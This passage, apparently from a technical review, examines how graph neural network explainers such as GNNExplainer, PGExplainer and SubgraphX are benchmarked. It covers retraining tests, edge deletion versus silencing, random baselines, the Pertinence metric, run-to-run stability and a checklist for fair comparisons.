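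Across seven explainers and six datasets, networks retrained on graphs with the explanation's edges removed kept nearly all their accuracy, even when every graph lost its ten highest-scoring edges. In the AIDS dataset, that is most of the average molecule's 16 bonds. Networks retrained on the explanations alone usually became more accurate as the explanations grew, but rarely matched the original accuracy.

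Kosan and colleagues report numbers for SubgraphX and charts for the other methods. After ten edges were deleted, SubgraphX's Reproducibility− was 1.00 on AIDS, 0.99 on Mutagenicity, 0.92 on NCI1 and 0.86 on IMDB-B. They call the SubgraphX results unreliable because it was so slow that they explained only the test graphs. For Mutag, this leaves about 19 molecules for both training and testing. SubgraphX's Reproducibility+ on Mutag was 1.08 with four edges, 0.11 with five and 1.08 again with seven. Since the original network's accuracy was 0.925, a value of 1.08 means that the retrained network classified every test molecule correctly.

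Kosan and colleagues' evidence does not establish their conclusion that explainers "hardly capture the real cause of the GNN predictions", because the retrained network may rely on different edges from the original. In the earlier case, edge 3 is present whenever edges 1 and 2 are, and the original network relies on edges 1 and 2. An explainer that marks those two edges is therefore correct. After they are deleted, a new network can learn to look for edge 3 and still classify every graph correctly, which gives a perfect explanation a Reproducibility− of 1.

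The results show that these datasets contain more information about the label than any ten-edge explanation covers. Someone who wants to know what makes a molecule mutagenic should therefore not treat such an explanation as complete. Kosan and colleagues make a similar point elsewhere in the paper, writing that explainers capture specific signals learned by the network, not all the signals in the data.

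Retraining can also leak the label. Suppose an explainer marks three edges in every positive graph and none in the negative ones. The new network can then learn the class from the number of missing edges, so its accuracy stays high even if the deleted edges held all the original evidence. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, raise this objection to ROAR. As a compromise, they fine-tune the network on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, so the training doesn't depend on any explainer, and then use that network to measure robust fidelity.

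F-Fidelity also limits how much of the input the test may remove. If the fine-tuning removed at most 10% of a graph of 1,000 edges, the test can delete at most 100 edges, even from an explanation of 400. Robust fidelity lacks this limit, so deleting a fixed share of a very large explanation can still produce a graph unlike the training data. The published experiments on F-Fidelity cover images, time series and text, so the main reason to use it on graphs is that the problem is similar. Fine-tuning also changes the network, though less than retraining from scratch, so an explanation of the original network may not fit the fine-tuned one.

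Some evidence from graphs suggests that lightly adapting the classifier to the altered graphs helps. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that some explanations had worse fidelity until this was done, and attributes the problem mainly to distribution shift. Its main evaluation still relies on human-annotated answers, partly because fidelity favours explanations with redundant edges.

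### What counts as removing an edge

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) identifies a more basic ambiguity, between deleting an edge and silencing it. Deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on the edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Silencing leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero.

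Suppose a node has three neighbours and its layer divides each message by the number of neighbours. Deleting two of the edges raises the weight of the remaining message from 1/3 to 1, whereas setting the messages on those two edges to zero leaves it at 1/3. Part of the change in output after a deletion therefore comes from reweighting the edges that remain.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deleting an edge and silencing its message always give the same result in a GIN, which adds messages without weighting them. The results can differ in a GCN or a GAT. This matters for GNNExplainer because PyTorch Geometric's version applies its mask to the messages after the network has calculated the weights. It therefore learns which edges matter when their messages are silenced, while a benchmark that deletes edges tests the effect of removing them before the weights are calculated.

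They measured the consequences on nine graph-classification datasets, training networks with ten seeds at each of four depths. For each explanation, they removed up to half of the edges in order of importance and recorded the total change in the output. The comparison covers 11 combinations of dataset and network, eight with a GCN and three with GATv2, a variant of the GAT. They built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one based on deletion and one on silencing. In nine of the 11 combinations, each version scored higher on the test that matched its construction. A benchmark could therefore favour one explainer over another solely because of how it removes edges.

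For GNNExplainer, they kept each explanation fixed and scored it with both silencing and deletion. The two scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations when they measured the network's raw output for the predicted class, and in nine when they measured its probability. The method that gave the higher score varied. On BA-2Motifs with a GCN, it was silencing for the raw output and deletion for the probability. They call this part of the study exploratory because GNNExplainer often ranked the edges differently when they restarted it on the same graph.

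Deleting edges is the better test of what would happen if a bond or a citation did not exist, and silencing them is the better test of which messages the network used. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they removed edges, which output they measured, which class they tracked and whether they treated the two directions of an edge as one unit, and that they run the test both ways when the question doesn't settle how to remove edges.

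## Comparing explainers at equal size, against chance and at known cost

An explainer can improve most of its scores by marking more edges. Suppose explainer A's subgraphs yield the original prediction for 85 graphs out of 100, and explainer B's for 95. If A marked five edges per graph and B marked fifteen, these results don't show which is better, because A might have reached 98 with fifteen edges. Using the same threshold for both explainers doesn't guarantee subgraphs of equal size. In the earlier example of a ten-edge graph, a threshold of 0.5 keeps three edges, but it would keep all ten if another explainer ranked the edges identically and gave them weights between 0.6 and 0.9.

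To compare explainers at equal size, researchers usually sort each explainer's edges by score and keep the top k. Kosan and colleagues do this in GNNX-Bench and plot sufficiency against k.

Keeping only the top k edges tests how well an explainer ranks edges as well as which ones it selects. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found in *GInX-Eval* that RCExplainer and PGExplainer select informative edges but rank them poorly. A small k penalizes such explainers most.

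### What ten edges mean on different datasets

GNNX-Bench's main comparison of factual explainers uses nine graph-classification datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the average number of edges per graph, the share of that average that ten edges represent, and the test accuracy of the GCN being explained.

| Dataset | What the graphs represent | Average edges | Share in ten edges | GCN accuracy |
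|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-SST2 | Sentences from film reviews | 9 | All | 0.96 |
| AIDS | Molecules | 16 | 62% | 1.00 |
| Mutag | Molecules | 20 | 51% | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity | Molecules | 31 | 33% | 0.87 |
| NCI1 | Molecules | 32 | 31% | 0.82 |
| Proteins | Proteins | 73 | 14% | 0.84 |
| IMDB-B | Actors who appeared in the same films | 97 | 10% | 0.83 |
| REDDIT-B | Online discussions | 498 | 2% | 0.90 |
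| DD | Proteins | 716 | 1% | 0.74 |

A fixed k makes explainers comparable within a dataset but not across datasets. Ten edges cover an average sentence in Graph-SST2, so even a random ranking gets near-perfect sufficiency there, but they are only about 1% of an average DD graph. Keeping a fixed share of edges, as GraphXAI does, can make explanations too large to read. A quarter of an average DD graph is 179 edges, far more than a person can read.

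Comparisons at equal size also depend on how edges are counted. Many programs store an undirected edge twice, once in each direction, so "the top ten edges" can mean ten bonds or as few as five. The published dataset statistics seem to mix the two conventions. In GNNX-Bench's list, Mutagenicity has about one edge per atom, while ogbg-molhiv, another set of small molecules, has more than two per atom.

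A counterfactual explainer sets its own number of changes, so a benchmark has to report that number alongside the success rate. Lower sufficiency is better for these explainers because the goal is to change the prediction. On the AIDS dataset, CLEAR had better sufficiency than RCExplainer (0.84 against 0.91), but it changed 165 edges per graph on average, about ten times as many as the average molecule contains, while RCExplainer changed one.

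### Seven factual explainers in GNNX-Bench

Kosan and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX, TAGExplainer, GEM, CF² and RCExplainer, with the last two set to give purely factual explanations. The network was a three-layer GCN with 20-dimensional node vectors. They trained the inductive explainers on 80% of the graphs and scored them on all the graphs. Including the training graphs could have inflated these explainers' scores, but a second run on the held-out 10% gave similar results.

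No explainer came first on every dataset. RCExplainer did exceptionally well on Mutag but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2, and GNNExplainer's rank also varied by dataset. PGExplainer was consistently weaker than the other inductive methods on the held-out graphs. Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer to users who need an inductive method and GNNExplainer to those who can fit each input separately, because these two had the highest average sufficiency. Some methods ran out of memory on some datasets and are missing from those comparisons, so the averages do not all cover the same graphs.

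Measuring sufficiency helps GNNExplainer, because its loss is lower when the masked graph yields the original prediction, which is very close to what sufficiency measures. GNNExplainer also minimises that loss separately for every graph it explains. Kosan and colleagues give both as reasons for its good results. They attribute RCExplainer's results to its use of decision regions, the sets of graph vectors to which the network assigns the same class.

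Explanations with high sufficiency were not always ones a chemist would accept. In one Mutag molecule, the known cause of mutagenicity is an NO₂ group attached to a benzene ring, and CF² came closest to marking this structure. RCExplainer's explanation was compact and did well on the numerical measures, but Kosan and colleagues judged that it would mean nothing to an expert. One example is not enough to show which method is better for chemistry, but it is a reason to inspect some explanations before adopting the method that scores highest.

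### Why sufficiency can fall as edges are added

In GNNX-Bench, larger explanations sometimes preserved the prediction less often than smaller ones, for example with PGExplainer on Mutag.

The reason is that an edge's effect depends on which other edges are present, and some edges are evidence against the predicted class. Suppose a network adds up evidence and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. In the ten-edge graph, the triangle contributes +2, edges 4 and 5 together contribute −3, and edges 6 and 7 together contribute +2. The whole graph totals +1, so it is positive. An explainer that ranks the edges in numerical order gives these results:

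| Edges kept | Total evidence | Prediction | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +2 | Positive | Yes |
| 1 to 5 | −1 | Negative | No |
| 1 to 7 | +1 | Positive | Yes |

Ranking edges 6 and 7 above edges 4 and 5 would have avoided the drop. According to Kosan and colleagues, the curves fall because the explainer learns an approximation of how edges act together and can add a harmful edge where that approximation is wrong.

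This explainer would look like a failure in a benchmark that reports only k = 5 and perfect in one that reports only k = 3. Averaging over sizes, as Kosan and colleagues do in one summary chart, makes the result depend less on a single k but does not show where the curves cross.

### Turning SubgraphX's subgraphs into edge scores

SubgraphX scores whole subgraphs rather than single edges, so it has no edge ranking to cut at k. Kosan and colleagues built one by taking its 20 best subgraphs for each graph, counting how many of them contain each edge, and normalising the counts.

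This procedure ignores how the 20 subgraphs rank among themselves. In the ten-edge graph, let edges 1, 2 and 4 meet at one corner of the triangle, and let edge 3 join the other two corners. Suppose that SubgraphX, limited to three nodes, returns four subgraphs, with the best first:

1. edges 1, 2 and 3 (the triangle)
2. edges 1 and 4
3. edges 2 and 4
4. edges 4 and 5

Edge 4 appears three times, edges 1 and 2 twice each, and edges 3 and 5 once each, so the top three edges are 4, 1 and 2. SubgraphX ranked the right answer first, but the conversion replaces edge 3 with an edge of the chain.

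The counts also produce many ties, which the program must break somehow, because 20 subgraphs allow only 21 different totals. But counting could help by averaging out some of the random error in the Shapley values, and GNNX-Bench does not test which effect is larger. A fairer test would score SubgraphX's best subgraph unchanged and give every other explainer the same number of edges on that graph.

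### The cost of SubgraphX

SubgraphX took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 graphs from Mutagenicity, about 220 seconds per graph, on a workstation with four V100 graphics processors. At that rate, all 4,337 graphs would take 11 days. SubgraphX's results therefore cover only the test graphs, while the main results for the other methods cover the entire datasets. Mutag's test set is so small that a single graph changes sufficiency by about five percentage points.

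Mahlau, Kayser and Berg (2023), in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, rewrote SubgraphX, repeated some of the original experiments on a smaller scale, and found a much smaller computational burden. Their version took about seven times as long as GNNExplainer and gave explanations with higher fidelity on MUTAG and on Karate Club, a dataset that the original paper had not used. In a 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, GNNExplainer's average times ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds per explanation. Seven times that is 6 to 19 seconds, far below 220 seconds, though the comparison is inexact because the hardware, graphs and code all differ.

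SubgraphX's settings could account for much of the gap. Mahlau and colleagues found that the numbers of search iterations and Monte Carlo samples mattered most, and that raising either improves quality but takes longer. A running time for SubgraphX is therefore hard to interpret without these two numbers. Mahlau and colleagues also made SubgraphX faster and raised its fidelity by starting the search greedily and scoring subgraphs with fidelity instead of the Shapley value. Some of the gain in fidelity is to be expected, because the modified search optimises the same measure used in the test.

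If an inductive explainer trains for ten minutes and then takes 0.01 seconds per graph, and another method needs no training but takes one second per graph, the inductive one saves time only after about 600 graphs.

### What would random edges score?

Comparing explainers with each other does not show whether any of them does better than chance. Suppose a network classifies every small fragment as negative, and 80 of the 100 test graphs are negative. Five edges picked at random then have a sufficiency of 0.80, so an explainer that scores 0.82 is barely better than chance. GNNX-Bench's factual comparison does not include a random ranking, so its curves show which explainer did better but not how much better than chance it was.

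A random baseline is very easy to add. He and colleagues built one by giving each edge a random score between 0 and 1. They also tested Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if strengthening it would raise the network's output and 0 otherwise. This rule needs only one gradient, so an explainer that takes hundreds of steps per graph should at least beat it. On simple models, Positive Gradients closely approximated GNNExplainer's masks.

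### A benchmark built around chance

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a benchmark whose main score includes a comparison with chance. It tests eight explainers: GNNExplainer, GraphMask, Saliency, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). GraphMask learns which of the network's messages are unnecessary, and Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. PGExplainer and SubgraphX did not meet the selection criteria.

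Nerini and colleagues used ten tasks, one on nodes and one on edges for each of five datasets. Six are classification tasks, on Cora, BA-Shapes and a network of GitHub developers. The other four are regression tasks, where the GNN predicts a number, such as a film's average rating. They trained a two-layer GCN and a two-layer GAT for each task and explained 100 predictions per task, which gave 16,000 combinations of explainer, network and target. They ran each explainer many times on the same target to measure how much the results varied, producing about two million explanations in total.

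Effective Compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, so lower is better. For edges, the program works as follows:

1. Sort the edges within the network's reach from most to least important.
2. Delete them one at a time in that order, and run the network after each deletion.
3. Stop when the predicted class changes or, in regression, when the output passes a threshold. Stop in any case after 100 deletions or when no edges are left.
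4. Record the number of deletions.

For features, the program replaces values with those of a typical example from another class instead of deleting them. If there are several other classes, it records the smallest number of replacements.

Pertinence measures whether the explainer's order does more damage than a random order. Let K be the Effective Compactness, C(k) the network's output after the first k changes in the explainer's order, and R_j(k) the output after k changes in the j-th of N random orders. Then

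Pertinence = (1/N) Σ_j (1/K) Σ_k 1[C(k) < R_j(k)], with k running from 1 to K.

A score of 1 means the explainer's order lowered the output more than every random order at every step. The program draws between 30 and 100 random orders, stopping early once the average is precise enough or clearly different from 0.5. It drew 35 to 40 on average.

### GNNExplainer did well on features and poorly on edges

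The table gives average results for node classification. The columns for features replaced and edges deleted give Effective Compactness, and the times come from a machine with an A100 GPU.

| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Features replaced | Edges deleted | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 0.87 |
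| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 | 0.01 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 0.01 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 3.36 |

GNNExplainer ranked features almost as well as Input×Gradient, but its edge ranking scored barely above 0.5, the score Nerini and colleagues expect from chance. Its edge scores on the other three kinds of task were similar, between 0.48 and 0.60, while Input×Gradient's were between 0.83 and 1.00. Input×Gradient also ran nearly 90 times as fast as GNNExplainer on node classification, and Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default. Integrated Gradients scored about the same as Input×Gradient but took roughly 100 times as long.

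They attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the network's internals, which forces these methods to rely on random perturbations. This is wrong about GNNExplainer, which fits its mask by gradient descent through the network. A more likely cause is its random start, which can largely determine how it ranks the edges it favours. Input×Gradient has no random start, and it uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. The test may also disadvantage GNNExplainer because it deletes edges, whereas the implementation in PyTorch Geometric, the library this benchmark is built on, learns from silenced messages.

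The results also qualify GraphFramEx's finding that Saliency was best on real datasets. GraphFramEx did not test Input×Gradient, which beat Saliency here in node classification on Pertinence and Effective Compactness, for features and for edges. Saliency usually ignores the gradient's sign, so it can rank an edge highly even when deleting that edge would increase the network's confidence in its original prediction.

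Effective Compactness separates the methods less well. On node classification, GNNExplainer needed only about four more edge deletions than Input×Gradient, although their edge Pertinence scores were far apart. Part of the problem is that if a node has three edges within reach, the program records 3 whether the prediction changes on the third deletion or never changes. A low average can therefore mean concise explanations or small neighbourhoods. In edge regression, all eight methods averaged between 48 and 51 feature replacements, so the measure hardly distinguished them.

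### Ties and the 0.5 baseline

Pertinence counts a step as a success only if the explainer's order gives a strictly lower output, so ties count as failures. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can therefore score below 0.5 without being worse than random.

The ten-edge graph shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the network outputs 1 if the triangle is intact and 0 otherwise, and the explainer ranks edge 1 first. Deleting edge 1 changes the prediction, so K is 1 and no ranking could be better. A random order starts with one of the seven chain edges 70% of the time, and the explainer scores a success. The other 30% of the time, the random order starts with a triangle edge, so both outputs are 0 and the tie counts as a failure. The best possible ranking therefore scores 0.70.

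A random ranking scores about 0.29 on average in this example, well below 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would raise the two scores to 0.85 and about 0.53. Real networks output probabilities that change gradually, so exact ties should be less common for edges than in this example. Ties are probably common for features such as Cora's, which record whether each of 1,433 words occurs in a paper. Most words are absent from any given paper, and replacing one absent word with another changes nothing.

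Feature Pertinence can also be low when the typical example of another class represents that class poorly. If the class consists of several distinct groups, replacing features with those of one example may not move the prediction steadily towards the class, and a random order can do nearly as well as the explainer's.

GNNExplainer's 0.54 on edges may therefore be further above chance than it looks. The gap between this score and Input×Gradient's 0.86 is harder to dismiss, because both methods were scored against the same targets with the same rule for ties. Nerini and colleagues nevertheless advise in their guidelines rejecting explanations that score below 0.5, with a caveat for difficult tasks. Scoring random rankings with the same program and using their average as the baseline for each dataset would be safer.

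Outsiders can't easily check how often ties occurred because company copyright prevents the release of the proprietary library. The paper includes pseudocode for the metrics, and selected code is available on request, so others could rebuild the benchmark, though they can't rerun the original.

### Different programs under the same name

A benchmark tests a particular program with particular settings, and most explainers exist in several versions. Lustrewilkin's *PGExplainer*, an online copy of the method's TensorFlow code, lists three reimplementations by other groups. One comes from a replication study by Holdijk and co-authors, which, according to the page, used different GCN models from the TensorFlow code.

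GNNX-Bench takes its code for both PGExplainer and GNNExplainer from that replication and adapts it to its own networks. PGExplainer computes edge scores from the network's node vectors, so changing the network changes both its input and the predictions it explains. Its weak results in GNNX-Bench are therefore evidence about one reimplementation on one set of GCNs. Running the TensorFlow version on the same networks would show how much of the weakness comes from the method.

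A single setting can reverse the ranking of two explainers. CF² has a parameter that balances factual against counterfactual reasoning. The paper that introduced CF² set this parameter to 0.6 and reported that CF² beat CF-GNNExplainer. Kosan and colleagues set it to 0, for purely counterfactual explanations, and expected CF² to get better at finding counterfactuals, but it changed the prediction for only about 1% of the nodes on Tree-Grid, compared with 91% for CF-GNNExplainer. They suggest that the penalty on explanation size dominated the loss, so the parameter had little influence.

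Kosan and colleagues found that running both of TAGExplainer's stages gave much the same sufficiency as running only the first.

The test procedure needs as much scrutiny as the explainer. In seven cases, Di Mauro and colleagues found a clear difference in raw output between silencing and deleting GNNExplainer's edges. Silencing gave the higher score in five and deletion in two, so no simple correction can make results from the two procedures comparable.

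### A checklist for a fair comparison

- **Networks and inputs.** Give every explainer the same trained networks and the same graphs. If SubgraphX can cover only 435 graphs, score the others on those 435 too.
- **Held-out graphs.** Score inductive explainers on graphs that they did not see in training.
- **Size.** Plot scores for several values of k and give the average number of edges per graph. Report graphs with k edges or fewer separately, because the explanation is then the whole graph.
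- **Edges.** State whether an undirected edge counts once or twice, and whether the test deletes edges or silences them.
- **Subgraph methods.** Score the subgraph that the method returns, and match the other explainers to its size.
- **Chance.** Run random rankings through the complete procedure on every dataset, and add a simple gradient ranking.
- **Ties.** State how the program breaks ties between edges at the cut and how it counts ties between scores.
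- **Settings.** Name the code and its version, list the steps, penalties, temperatures and sample counts, and spend the same effort on tuning each method.
- **Failures.** Report how often a method ran out of memory or never changed the prediction, and compare averages only over datasets that all the methods completed.
- **Time.** Give training time and time per explanation separately, along with the hardware.

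## Repeating the test with other random seeds and other network architectures

An explainer can mark different edges when someone runs it twice on the same prediction, so a result from a single run may not hold up in the next one. Three changes can produce a new explanation:

- The explainer starts from a different random seed, while the trained network stays the same.
- Someone trains the same architecture again from new starting weights, and sometimes on a new split of the data.
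- A different architecture replaces the old one, such as a GAT in place of a GCN.

These effects accumulate. A GAT differs from a GCN in both design and weights, and explaining it takes a new run of the explainer. Suppose the overlap is 0.70 between two runs on the same GCN, 0.55 between runs on two separately trained GCNs, and 0.50 between runs on a GCN and a GAT. Most of the disagreement between the GCN and the GAT then comes from the explainer's own randomness and from retraining, because changing the architecture lowers the overlap by only another 0.05. Reporting the 0.50 alone would make the architecture seem to matter much more than it does.

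### Three runs on the same network

Kosan and colleagues ran five factual explainners on a GCN with three seeds each. They kept the ten highest-scoring edges from every run and compared the runs in pairs by Jaccard similarity (edges in both explanations divided by edges in either). The table gives the average similarity of the three pairs. GNNX-Bench does not report a chance level, so the last column estimates the overlap between two random choices of ten edges.

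| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer | TAGExplainer | CF² | Chance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Proteins | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Mutag | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| IMDB-B | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| AIDS | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| NCI1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

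Jaccard similarity falls quickly as explanations diverge. If two explanations have ten edges each and share five, their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. GNNExplainer's score of 0.18 on IMDB-B means that two runs share about three edges out of ten, while RCExplainer's 0.73 means they share more than eight.

GNNExplainer gave the least consistent explanations on five of the six datasets, which fits its random starting mask and the differences between restarts that Di Mauro and colleagues saw. RCExplainer was the most consistent on every dataset except Mutagenicity.

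Agreement between the pairs of runs behind these averages varies more for some explainers than for others. For GNNExplainer and CF², the three pairs differ by at most 0.01 on every dataset. For RCExplainer on NCI1, the second and third runs agree at 0.94, but each agrees with the first at only 0.71. For TAGExplainer on Mutag, the second and third runs agree at 0.72, but each agrees with the first at 0.43 or less.

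The likely reason is that GNNExplainer and CF² fit every graph separately, so their random errors average out over a dataset. An inductive explainer trains once per seed, so one unusual training run affects its explanations of all the graphs. Three seeds are enough to estimate GNNExplainer's average consistency quite precisely, but they provide only three independent training runs each for PGExplainer, RCExplainer and TAGExplainer.

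### How much overlap chance produces

Let a graph have M edges, and let two explanations each pick k of them at random. Each edge in the first explanation has a probability of k/M of being in the second, so the two share k²/M edges on average. The expected Jaccard similarity is then roughly

(k²/M) / (2k − k²/M) = k / (2M − k).

Mutagenicity averages 30.8 edges per graph, so the estimated overlap between two random choices of ten edges is 10/51.5, or 0.19. The estimate rises to 0.45 for AIDS, because the average molecule has only 16.2 edges and two choices of ten must share several. For IMDB-B, which averages 96.5 edges, it is 0.05.

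Part of GNNExplainer's apparent improvement from IMDB-B to AIDS therefore comes from the size of the graphs. Its scores on the two datasets differ by 0.62, but its margins over the chance estimate differ by only 0.22 (0.13 on IMDB-B and 0.35 on AIDS).

The estimates are probably too low, because they assume every graph has the average number of edges. A graph with ten edges or fewer always scores 1, since both explanations contain all its edges. If half the molecules in a dataset had 8 edges and half had 24, the average would be 16 and the formula would give 0.45. The true chance level would be 0.63, the average of 1 for the smaller molecules and 0.26 for the larger ones.

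The estimate also depends on how the program counts edges. If it ranks the two directions of each bond separately, the estimate for Mutagenicity drops from 0.19 to 0.09. A benchmarker can avoid both problems by drawing two random rankings for every graph, passing them through the same code as the explanations and averaging the overlap.

### Why another benchmark reports a stability of 0.96

In their July 2026 benchmark, Nerini and colleagues also compared repeated runs on the same trained network. GNNExplainer looks almost perfectly stable in this comparison, with an edge stability of 0.96 for both node and edge classification, 0.98 for node regression and 0.99 for edge regression. GraphMask scores between 0.80 and 0.89, and the six other methods, which make no random draws, score 1.00.

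The score depends on all the weights in the soft mask, whereas GNNX-Bench looks only at which edges come out on top. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the explainer twice on the same target and take the weights of the edges within the network's reach, s₁ and s₂.
2. Divide each list of weights by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, to get ŝ₁ and ŝ₂.
3. Compute the similarity 1 − ‖ŝ₁ − ŝ₂‖ / 2, where ‖ŝ₁ − ŝ₂‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists.
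4. Repeat for 30 to 100 pairs of runs and take the average.

Suppose the first mask on the ten-edge graph gives edges 1 to 5 a weight of 0.55 and edges 6 to 10 a weight of 0.45, and the second mask does the reverse. Each mask has a Euclidean length of 1.59. The weights differ by 0.1 on every edge, so the distance between the masks is 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 before scaling and 0.20 after. The stability is therefore 0.90. But the two masks share none of their top five edges, so the Jaccard similarity of those edges is 0.

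Masks like GNNExplainer's also cannot score below 0.29 on this scale. They have no negative weights, so two scaled lists can be at most √2 apart, which is the distance between masks with no edge in common.

GNNExplainer's starting masks would already do well on this test. In PyTorch Geometric, most of the random starting weights lie close to 0.5, and the larger the graph, the closer they are. For two independent starting masks with many edges on a graph of N nodes, the expected stability works out at about

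1 − 1 / (2√N).

That is 0.95 for a graph of 100 nodes, or 0.99 if the program passes in all 2,708 nodes of Cora. Two unfitted GNNExplainer masks would therefore score about as high as the finished masks in the benchmark.

Fitting the mask tends to change the weights of all the edges that favour the prediction by similar amounts, so these weights stay nearly equal and their random starting values still determine their order. The mask can therefore be highly stable across seeds even when the top ten edges overlap little.

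Nerini and colleagues use the measure mainly to find explainers that need several runs before anyone relies on them, and it works for that because any value below 1 indicates randomness. They also advise that stability carries over reliably to new datasets, since it depends mostly on the algorithm. But the overlap of the top edges does not carry over, since GNNExplainer's ranges from 0.18 to 0.80 in GNNX-Bench. Someone who plans to show users ten edges should measure how consistently those ten edges reappear across runs.

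### Scores vary less than explanations

GNNExplainer's edges changed from run to run, but Kosan and colleagues found that its sufficiency hardly changed. They conclude that a prediction can have several explanations of similar quality, and that a single explanation cannot describe everything the network uses. One would expect this for a molecule with two benzene rings, where one run might mark the first ring and the next the second.

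A less favourable reading is that the score barely depends on which edges the explainer picks. Ten edges make up 62% of the average molecule in the AIDS dataset, so many different choices of ten may preserve the prediction. Testing a random ranking of edges would help to distinguish the two readings. If random edges are nearly as sufficient as GNNExplainer's, a steady sufficiency score is not evidence that there are several good explanations.

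To decide whether one explainer beats another, a benchmarker needs to know how much the scores vary. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, measured this for a new explainer that uses the same kind of tree search as SubgraphX. They reran it with several seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset and recorded the standard deviation of its fidelity, measured as a characterization score based on probabilities. On MUTAG, the standard deviation was between 0.005 and 0.017, depending on the size limit and the version of the method. On BA-2Motif, it was between 0.001 and 0.061.

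They then counted a lead over SubgraphX as real only if it was larger than

3 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods. With a limit of six edges on MUTAG, one version of the new method led by 0.031 and needed 0.041, so the comparison was undecided. The other version led by 0.041 and needed 0.032. On BA-2Motif every difference passed the test, with SubgraphX ahead at six and eight edges and the new method ahead at ten and twelve. On Proteins the new method scored higher throughout, but its leads did not pass.

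The tables of seed results cover only the new method. The thresholds for MUTAG imply that SubgraphX's fidelity had a standard deviation of about 0.01 at six edges, which suggests that its average score is fairly repeatable there. The thresholds don't show whether SubgraphX returned the same subgraphs.

The number of seeds is three in the text and five in the table captions. The standard deviations are rough with either number, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. The rule is probably cautious, because an average over 20 graphs varies more between seeds than an average over a full evaluation set. Few comparisons of graph explainers apply any such rule, and small leads in the published rankings may not hold under one.

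### Training the same network again

Measuring the effect of retraining alone requires an explainer with no randomness of its own. Sahoo and Mishra (2026) tested such an explainer in *GRAFT*. To rank node features for a class, GRAFT selects ten nodes whose vectors in the trained network are far apart, computes Integrated Gradients for each, and averages the magnitudes of the results. It makes no random draws, so it always returns the same ranking for a given network.

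One study trained four architectures on 13 node-classification datasets with five seeds each. One of the architectures was GraphSAGE, which transforms a node's own vector and the combined vector of its neighbours separately before adding them. Each seed determined both the starting weights and the data split. The study then computed the Jaccard similarity between the top 20 features from different seeds. The table shows six of the datasets.

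| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| CiteSeer | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| PubMed | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Photo | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Squirrel | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Texas | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Only five of the 52 combinations of dataset and architecture are above 0.5. With 500 to 8,415 features per dataset, chance would give 0.02 or less, so the networks do rely on some of the same features. But two networks with the same architecture, trained for the same task, usually have quite different lists of important features.

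The highest stability values are somewhat suspect. With only its top 20 features, the GIN on Squirrel has an accuracy of 0.200 for all five seeds, the same as always predicting one of the five classes. On Photo, which has eight classes, the GIN's accuracy is 0.134, also close to chance. These networks may respond so little to the features that many importance scores are tied. The program would then break the ties in the same order every time, giving near-perfect stability even though the explanations are meaningless.

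The 0.90 for the GCN on Cora is also odd, because the values are much lower on CiteSeer and PubMed, which are similar citation networks. A second experiment with the same settings gives 1.00, and in a third, one of the fidelity scores is the same to three decimal places for all five seeds. The five networks trained on Cora may have been less independent than expected from using different seeds.

These results are about features and whole classes, and the test did not include GNNExplainer, PGExplainer or SubgraphX. They still matter for any comparison between architectures, because they show that retraining the same architecture can greatly change an explanation.

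### Replacing the GCN

Kosan and colleagues also explained a GAT, a GIN and a GraphSAGE network trained on the same datasets, and compared each network's top ten edges with the GCN's. The table gives the average of the three comparisons. The number in brackets is the difference from the average agreement between seeds on the GCN.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
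| Mutagenicity | 0.43 (−0.04) | 0.63 (−0.06) | 0.51 (−0.21) |
| Proteins | 0.28 (0.00) | 0.36 (−0.07) | 0.40 (−0.48) |
| Mutag | 0.56 (−0.02) | 0.61 (+0.10) | 0.59 (−0.29) |
| IMDB-B | 0.17 (−0.01) | 0.50 (−0.20) | 0.30 (−0.43) |
| AIDS | 0.80 (0.00) | 0.84 (−0.01) | 0.82 (−0.14) |
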